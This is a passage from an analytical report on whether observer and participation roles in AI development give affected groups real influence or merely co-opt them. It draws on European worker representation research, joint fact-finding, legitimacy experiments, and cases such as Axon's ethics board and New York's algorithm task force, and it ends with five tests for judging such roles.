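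Jäger and colleagues also tested the hold-up problem. Some economists had predicted that companies with worker directors would invest less, for fear that workers would claim the returns once the money was spent. If anything, these companies had slightly more capital. This should partly reassure developers who fear that observers will exploit sunk costs. But the worker directors held only a third of board seats, so shareholders could outvote them, and a developer has no such power over a copyright holder.

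The Finnish law is a closer match to an observer role. From 1991, workers in firms with at least 150 employees had a right to be represented in management. Most firms and workers agreed on an advisory council. In interviews and a survey, the representatives said their job was to improve communication and did not believe it gave them direct power over decisions. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared firms above and below the threshold, before and after the law.

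Labour productivity rose by about 7 per cent in the firms the law covered, relative to the smaller ones. The share of workers who lost their jobs involuntarily fell by about 2 percentage points, from roughly 14 per cent. Wages rose by about 2.4 per cent, but that estimate was only marginally significant. The effect on layoffs may be smaller in normal times, because the country was in a deep recession, when a warning from management and a suggestion from the workforce could save jobs.

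*Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026), an overview of this research, reports no significant effect on wage growth or labour's share of national income after ten major European reforms, though these national estimates are imprecise. It suggests three reasons why the effects of representation are small: worker directors can nearly always be outvoted, many workplaces already consult their staff informally, and unions and labour law already deal with many of the problems that representation might solve.

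The lack of authority applies equally to people who observe AI development, but the other two reasons mostly do not, because few affected groups have informal access to a developer or an established system of bargaining with it. A formal observer role might therefore add more in AI than it did in European companies. However, Finnish representatives worked in the firms they advised and knew where time and materials were wasted. A novelist who attends four meetings at a laboratory has much less to offer its engineers. The Finnish study makes it plausible that well-informed observers could improve a model, but not that the developer would pay them much more for their data.

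### Agreeing on the study before the terms

In disputes over rivers, forests and pollution, each side often brings its own experts. The MIT Science Impact Collaborative's *Joint Fact-Finding* explains that the parties then use whatever data serves their position and dismiss the rest. In joint fact-finding, opponents instead agree on the questions, methods and experts, and negotiate only when they have the results.

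*A Dialogue, Not a Diatribe* (Karl, Susskind and Wallace, 2007) sets three minimum conditions. The affected groups choose both their representatives and the researchers, a neutral facilitator runs the meetings, and the responsible authority promises in writing to explain itself if it rejects the group's recommendations. That promise gives the participants a role in influencing the authority, which the organisations that followed Mímir did not have.

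In one of their cases, a California conservation district threatened in 1996 to sue over a flood-control project on the Guadalupe River, and two fishing groups joined the challenge. They agreed to negotiate with the project's four sponsors instead. The sponsors paid for the facilitators and an environmental consultant, but both answered to the whole group. Experts nominated by all sides compared the options and reported within seven months, and the parties approved a plan in July 1998. The critics could still have sued, so they had some power to refuse throughout the negotiations.

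A study of cancer in four towns in Maine was less conclusive. Many residents blamed the local paper mill, which employed about 35 per cent of the area's workers. The parties chose an epidemiologist together and agreed to study only whether cancer was unusually common, not what caused it. They then disagreed about what the results meant, and so did the outside reviewers they consulted. Nine of the ten committee members supported the final report. Karl and colleagues still count the case as a success because it led to cancer screening and a lasting health coalition. However, they advocate the method and chose cases they thought had gone well.

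Agreeing on a study beforehand may make bad news easier to accept. In Tasmania, conservation groups and the timber industry disagreed over 572,000 hectares of native forest. According to the Independent Verification Group's *Report of the Chairman*, the governments asked an expert panel to check both the industry's claims about timber supply and the conservationists' claims about the forest. Eco-Business' *review to settle forest protection dispute* reports that the signatories had agreed on the process and approved the panel's members. In the Parliament of Tasmania's *12 February 2013 Hobart morning session* (2013), one conservation organisation said it found the science strong enough to accept losing areas that had not passed the check. By then the parties had signed the *Tasmanian Forest Agreement 2012* (2012), in which they promised to support the outcome in public.

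Broader evidence is encouraging but limited. *Environmental Conflict Resolution* (Emerson, Orr and colleagues, 2009) examined 52 American cases in which a mediator or facilitator helped the parties. Relevant information that everyone trusted contributed to good outcomes, partly by helping people work together. In earlier research, between 61 and 93 per cent of such processes ended in agreement. But in the 2009 study, the participants themselves rated both the information and the outcomes, and people who have just reached an agreement may remember the information more favourably. The study also had no comparison group of disputes without a mediator or facilitator.

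This method suits model training in one respect, because a developer can repeat a comparison run, which nobody can do with the cancer rate in four small towns. Before the first run, the two sides could agree on the data to compare, the number of repeats, the tests and the size of difference that would justify a payment. They would still have to argue about how much money a test score is worth. Groups also take a risk if they promise in advance to accept the results, since novelists who had done so before Mímir would have been bound by a score that depended partly on commas.

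## Do observer roles add legitimacy, or do they absorb opposition?

Observer roles can do either, depending mainly on what observers are allowed to do with what they learn. Experiments suggest that people seldom accept a decision they dislike just because they, or somebody representing them, took part in it. But a developer can use a group's attendance to reassure ministers, customers and journalists, who rarely know what the group said.

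### Rightful decisions and accepted ones

A decision is rightful if the people who made it had the authority to do so and gave proper weight to those it affects. Philosophers disagree about when a decision meets these conditions. Social scientists instead measure whether people believe a decision is legitimate, usually by asking them how fair the procedure was or how willing they are to accept the result.

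Belief can grow without any change in rightfulness. Suppose a city uses a model to decide which tenants its housing inspectors visit. A tenants' association objects that the model counts rent arrears, and the city ignores the objection. The mayor then sends every tenant a courteous letter explaining the choice. If more tenants now think the choice was fair, its legitimacy as belief has increased, although the tenants have no more say than before. (An honest explanation may make a decision slightly more rightful, since people can dispute the reasons. A well-written pretext could raise belief just as much.)

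De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) found that people accept a decision-making process more readily if they can see the reasoning, and that a careful explanation after a closed meeting can be enough. Full openness did better only when it revealed respectful, rational argument. *It's Not Over When It's Over?* reports two survey experiments on Swedish school closures, which suggest that authorities can also strengthen people's belief in their legitimacy after a decision by explaining it, hearing complaints or softening its effects. This did not depend on how they had reached the decision.

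A developer that wanted only acceptance would therefore have little need for observers. It could decide in private and publish a good explanation, without the risk that a union delegate would see its engineers argue about a flaw.

### Taking part and getting your way

Political scientists in Gothenburg ran 27 experiments on how much it matters how a decision is made. In 18, Swedes read about a proposal, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools, and said what outcome they wanted. They then learned the outcome and who had decided it, for instance local voters, elected politicians or expert officials. In the other nine, the researchers gave school classes money, worth about $290 on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration, and varied how each class made its choice.

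Getting the preferred outcome raised people's willingness to accept a decision about twice as much as a better procedure did, even when that procedure was a direct vote, which gives people far more say than an observer role. Whether experts or elected representatives decided rarely made any difference. In 25 of 27 experiments, people whose side had won also rated the procedure as fairer.

The researchers then asked 1,001 Swedish adults about a local ban on begging, a live political issue at the time. Deciding by referendum instead of leaving it to politicians had no statistically significant overall effect on acceptance. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* (Arnesen, 2017) also found that people whose side won considered the decision much more acceptable.

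Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam note that democratic theorists often recommend discussion and direct voting as ways to make people see decisions as legitimate. Discussion may add little when people already have a vote. In one of their classroom experiments, pupils who could debate before voting did not rate the procedure as fairer than pupils who voted without debate did.

These results cast doubt on the simplest version of the co-optation argument, in which a few meetings are enough to pacify a group. Most members of a writers' union never see a training experiment and only hear that a delegate attended. This is more like having a representative decide than voting themselves. They will probably judge the result by what they are paid. But the experiments tested reactions to single decisions, mostly among teenagers, and the researchers think fair procedures may still build trust over many years.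 The experiments also did not test delegates who spend months with a developer and come to like its staff.

### Where the idea of co-optation comes from

The American government created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor farming region. Its leaders said they worked through local institutions, which they called the "grass roots". In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the agency, the sociologist Philip Selznick defined co-optation as bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert threats to its stability or existence. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) credits the book with inspiring scholars to study organisations as places where interest groups struggle for power.

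Selznick described two forms of co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organisation shares the outward signs of authority and some of the work but keeps the power, as the TVA largely did with its local farmers' associations. In informal co-optation, an organisation quietly gives real power to a group strong enough to harm it. The TVA did this with the state agricultural colleges and the farm lobby allied with them. As a result, its farm programme shifted towards better-off farmers, and the agency turned against other parts of the New Deal.

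So an organisation that absorbs its critics may end up serving them. A newspaper group that can withhold its archive resembles the farm lobby, while a welfare council that can only write letters is more like the farmers' associations. The TVA's bargain also hurt people outside it, mainly poorer farmers whom neither side represented. Norway's trade journalists, whom the newspaper agreement excludes, may be in a similar position.

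Arnstein was writing about American programmes for rebuilding poor city districts, on which she had advised the government. Her ladder has eight rungs. She does not count the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, as participation. In therapy, officials try to "cure" participants of their views. She calls the next three, informing, consultation and placation, "tokenism". Citizens gain real power only with partnership, delegated power and citizen control. She wrote that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless".

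Arnstein's ladder ranks participation only by the power people have inside a process, so an observer role counts as tokenism however much the observers learn. That seems too harsh when they can use the knowledge outside the process. The Norwegian newspapers had no vote on Mímir, but once they knew the results, they used older agreements to stop a release.

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) apply the argument to AI and warn of "participation-washing". They point out that some participation is unpaid work, such as labelling photographs to prove you are not a robot, and some is consultation through short projects that leave the developer with no lasting commitment. They call participation justice only when partnerships are long-term and benefit both sides, and they doubt that a company can manage this under commercial pressure. They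 also warn that workshops can become a performance when cities require them before approving a building project. The same could happen if a law required developers to invite observers.

*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes an older precedent from the 1920s, when the British Empire ruled parts of Africa through local chiefs and used their authority to make its own look legitimate. The paper's modern example is Masakhane, a community of more than 400 volunteers who produced benchmarks for translating English into 39 African languages. Companies could use this work to build profitable products and come to be seen as the authorities on those languages, while the speakers benefit little. Six of the paper's seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind, so some people in the industry share this worry. Birhane and colleagues still want more participation, but argue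 that exercises run by private companies cannot replace democratic politics.

### How observers lose their independence

The host can weaken opposition by setting the agenda. For example, someone who thinks a system should not exist may spend the meeting discussing how its warnings should look, and the minutes may then record a suggestion instead of an objection. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues examined 80 research papers on participatory AI projects and interviewed 12 people who had written them. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface. Only eight let them influence the model, for instance which data it used or the score at which it acted, and only eight involved them in deciding what the system was for. None let them rule out AI. Interviewees said participants could often discuss only how a system would be used, not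 whether it would be used.

The last finding partly reflects how the researchers chose the papers. They looked for projects that had designed an AI system, so they probably would have missed any project that stopped because residents said no. This matters less for the finding about the model, since those projects all had a system to discuss and 72 of them still excluded it from discussion.

A host can also choose who attends. Project leaders picked the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, often based on assumptions about their background, and one interviewee's method was to "just talk to some of your friends". Only six projects found people through existing relationships with a community. Selection by project leaders can favor agreeable participants even when the leaders aren't seeking them, because the people easiest to reach are often those who already get on with the institution. Cooper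 and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, call the staff who arrange these contacts "brokers" and study how they manage power between the two sides.

Sometimes the affected people are absent. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a project on educational AI in which teachers had to imagine they were children. In another project, a participant trained a model of their preferences, which would then vote on their behalf for an unspecified time, even if they later changed their mind.

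Confidentiality can keep representatives from reporting back to their members, as in the Writers Guild's meetings with studios. It also weakens critics who stayed outside. They can speak freely but know less, and the host can answer that the critics' own representatives have seen the facts.

Money can also weaken opposition, though more slowly. Attending meetings takes time, and a small organisation may come to depend on the developer's fees, grants or training. Its leaders then have something to lose by objecting, even if nobody threatens them. Dependence does not always lead to silence. The American teachers' union negotiated firm terms with Microsoft even though technology companies fund its AI academy. But the union had other income and a large membership, which most community groups lack.

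Finally, a developer can present attendance as approval. In Amsterdam, the city's research platform credited the Participation Council with valuable input even after the council had asked the city to end the project. *The urban right to AI* (2026) warns that the language of participation can legitimise decisions even when power is not shared. Presenting attendance as approval influences outsiders, so it could succeed even if every member of the group remained opposed.

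### Inside commercial labs

For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine people at AI companies and three outside experts, most of whom were already interested in public participation. Few could describe a participatory project they had worked on. The method they mentioned most often was asking outside experts for feedback, and Groves and colleagues concluded that participants had no power over decisions.

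One interviewee had enough money for participatory work but felt pressure to produce the results the company wanted. On one project, they were told to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants. They also described colleagues treating a conversation with a few Black people as proof that a product was fair. Companies had little reason to publish what they did, since the details might help competitors or attract bad publicity.

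The interviews took place between September 2022 and January 2023, just as ChatGPT made these companies famous, and a dozen people are too few to represent an industry. Some practices have also changed since then. Microsoft, for example, has negotiated with unions. The finding about publication will probably hold up longer. If a company lets observers in but publishes nothing about the visit, outsiders can't easily tell oversight from publicity.

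Most of this research also reflects the organisers' perspective. Delgado and colleagues interviewed researchers and practitioners, as did Kim and colleagues, who say that future studies should include community groups. Ajmani and colleagues conducted 12 interviews with a mix of activists, people whose data trains AI, and practitioners. The co-optation argument predicts that groups will criticise a developer less after they join its process, but none of these studies measures whether they do.

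### What official records leave out

In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) try to explain why consultation so often changes little. They read 22 documents about three American systems and argue that agencies decide in advance what kinds of comment their reports can include, so they record a question about data security but not a demand to scrap the system. They call this the "legibility trap".

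Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a model since 2016 to score families for the risk of child maltreatment. The county wrote that community engagement had been a priority and reported six meetings on the project. The outsiders named in its evaluation were service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. In the documents that Pandey and Saxena read, the families whose data the model uses never appear as participants. The documents also don't mention the objection that the model treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting.

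Detroit's police signed a contract for face recognition in 2017 without asking the public or the city council, and a coalition of civil rights groups opposed it for years. In September 2020 the activist Tawana Petty told a council meeting that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mainly white cities were banning it. The council still extended the contract, and one member explained that victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena argue that this response treated a charge of racial injustice as one preference among several. However, they rely on a radio station's report of the meeting, which may have left out part of the debate.

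The coalition then won a law requiring a public hearing and a council vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology. The law exempts emergencies and lets the police decide what counts as one. Petty said she was "beyond exhausted", a burden of participation that a list of meetings doesn't show.

In Oakland, California, the city council may approve surveillance technology only after it has considered the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and found that the benefits outweigh the costs. The city must also report on the technology every year. But the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to provide documents the commission had requested. A legal duty to consult observers doesn't help much if nobody enforces their right to information.

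Pandey and Saxena say their theory would fail if a good design process, without outside legal authority, had made an agency answer to a community over a system in use. They found no such case. The West Midlands ethics committee comes fairly close, because it could only advise, yet the police shelved the violence model partly on its advice. But that model was not yet in use, and the committee was mostly experts. The committee also published its minutes, and the prospect of public criticism may have partly made up for its lack of power.

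### New York's task force

In 2017 James Vacca, a member of New York's city council, proposed a law requiring city agencies to publish the source code of algorithms they used to police people, impose penalties or target services. After objections, the council instead passed a law creating a task force to study automated decision systems and make recommendations. The task force could not compel agencies to give it information.

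The mayor named the task force's members in May 2018, including city officials, academics and advocates. In April 2019 two of the academics, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, complained to the council that the city had still not given them the information they needed about the systems its agencies used. They argued that the task force could not produce useful recommendations without real examples. Its report in November proposed a central structure for managing automated systems but did not list the ones in use.

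The task force members could not see the systems, so they lacked even a proper observer role. The city, meanwhile, could point to the respected experts among them. The co-optation argument fits this part well, since a proposal to force disclosure had turned into two years of discussion. Nobody can know whether Vacca's original bill would have passed without the task force.

Membership did not stop Stoyanovich and Barocas from complaining in public, though, and their complaint carried weight because they could describe the secrecy first-hand. In December 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research group, published a "shadow report" with its own recommendations. A law passed in 2022 requires city agencies to report every year on the algorithmic tools they use. The task force's failure gave the law's supporters a good argument for compulsory disclosure, though it would be too generous to credit the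 task force with the law itself.

### The resignations at Axon

Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. Its members included academics, civil liberties advocates and people with experience of policing. The board could only advise, but when it recommended in 2019 against putting face recognition on body cameras, the company agreed. Judged by whether it changed a decision, the board achieved more than most participatory projects do.

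The board later spent about a year discussing a plan to arm police drones with Tasers. In May 2022 it voted eight to four against even a limited trial. Soon afterwards a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. The board had never reviewed drones for schools, and members had pleaded with the company not to go ahead. Nine members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project.

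The resignations were effective because the members knew the plan well and were free to explain their objections. Reporters could contrast Axon's announcement with a recent vote by its own board. The members would have had much less leverage if they had signed away the right to speak or had needed Axon's money.

They could also use this power only once. Axon replaced the board with a new advisory council and was not bound by the earlier advice. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list. The board had advised against something close to this in 2019 and delayed it for six years, but never gained any power to prevent it.

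### The case for taking part

The first argument for observer roles is that groups learn from them. A union official who has followed a training experiment knows what a comparison run is, which engineer to call with a question, and whether a claim in a press release is plausible. Birhane and colleagues point out that such benefits are real but gradual, and that a simple cost-benefit analysis will miss them. The Norwegian organisations had met the library's staff and knew Mímir's results before they negotiated, which must have saved some time.

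Observing also gives groups grounds for refusing in public. Amsterdam's council could call the welfare model disproportionate because the city had shown it the plan. Birhane and colleagues count refusal itself as a form of participation, citing Māori speakers who kept their recordings from companies. Staying away has drawbacks too. After the council withdrew, none of its members were there to question the bias tests, which overlooked parents.

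Some practitioners make a weaker argument. One told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" often meant two hours of somebody's time, but that this was "better than nothing". That may be true for the product, but participants could end up worse off if the developer then describes two hours of conversation as community support.

Groups have sometimes succeeded without being invited to observe AI development. The English doctors who got Foresight paused and the Politico journalists who got two AI tools closed had legal or contractual rights they could use. A group with such rights can benefit from observing but doesn't depend on it.

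A group with no such rights faces a harder choice. It has the most to learn from an invitation, since it has no other way to get the information. But joining risks weakening its public opposition, which may be its only means of pressure. Such a group should settle its conditions before the first meeting, above all that it can leave at any time and say why. It may also need practical help, since many participatory projects depend on training, translation and steady pay, according to *The urban right to AI*.

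### Five tests

An outsider can use the tests below to check whether an observer role lets people do more than attend. Pandey and Saxena draw similar conditions from Oakland, including a power to refuse that is set in advance and a body independent of the agency it oversees. The tests also suit private developers and unions.

- **A changed decision.** There should be a record of something the developer did differently because of the group. It must concern a matter the group cared about, since nearly any project can show a change to its user interface. A good plan may need no changes, so failing this test alone proves little.
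- **A right to publish.** Observers should be able to report what they saw and disagree in public, with narrow exceptions for personal data and genuine business secrets.
- **Independent experts.** The group should have a specialist who answers to it, even if the developer pays.
- **Power to refuse.** The group should be able to withhold something the developer needs or stop a use it objects to.
- **Accountability to members.** The people represented should be able to learn what their delegates did, and to instruct or replace them.

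The table applies these tests to the main cases. "Unknown" means that no published account settles the matter.

| Test | Mímir | GPT-NL | Writers Guild meetings | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed decision | Yes, but through older newspaper agreements | Yes, before signing; none known from the board | None known | Yes, some data removed |
| Right to publish | Unknown | Unknown | General conclusions only | Unknown, but the council objected in writing |
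| Independent experts | Lawyers, but no known technical expert | None known | None known | None known |
| Power to refuse | Newspapers could stop a release; authors could not | Strong before signing, weak afterwards | Strike, once the contract ends | No |
| Accountability to members | Partial: brief report, later a vote on licensing | Unknown | Partial: members vote without seeing the details | Unknown |

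None of the four cases passes every test, and no group is known to have had its own technical expert. In the two data projects, rights holders changed something important when they could refuse permission. There is no account of the meetings or the board producing a comparable change. Amsterdam is the exception. The council there had no power to refuse anything but still got some data removed, though the city could make that concession and keep the model.

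The many unknowns are themselves a problem. A developer could settle several by publishing the observers' terms of reference, a list of meetings and its replies to their objections. This would cost almost nothing and would also protect an honest developer from the charge of participation-washing.
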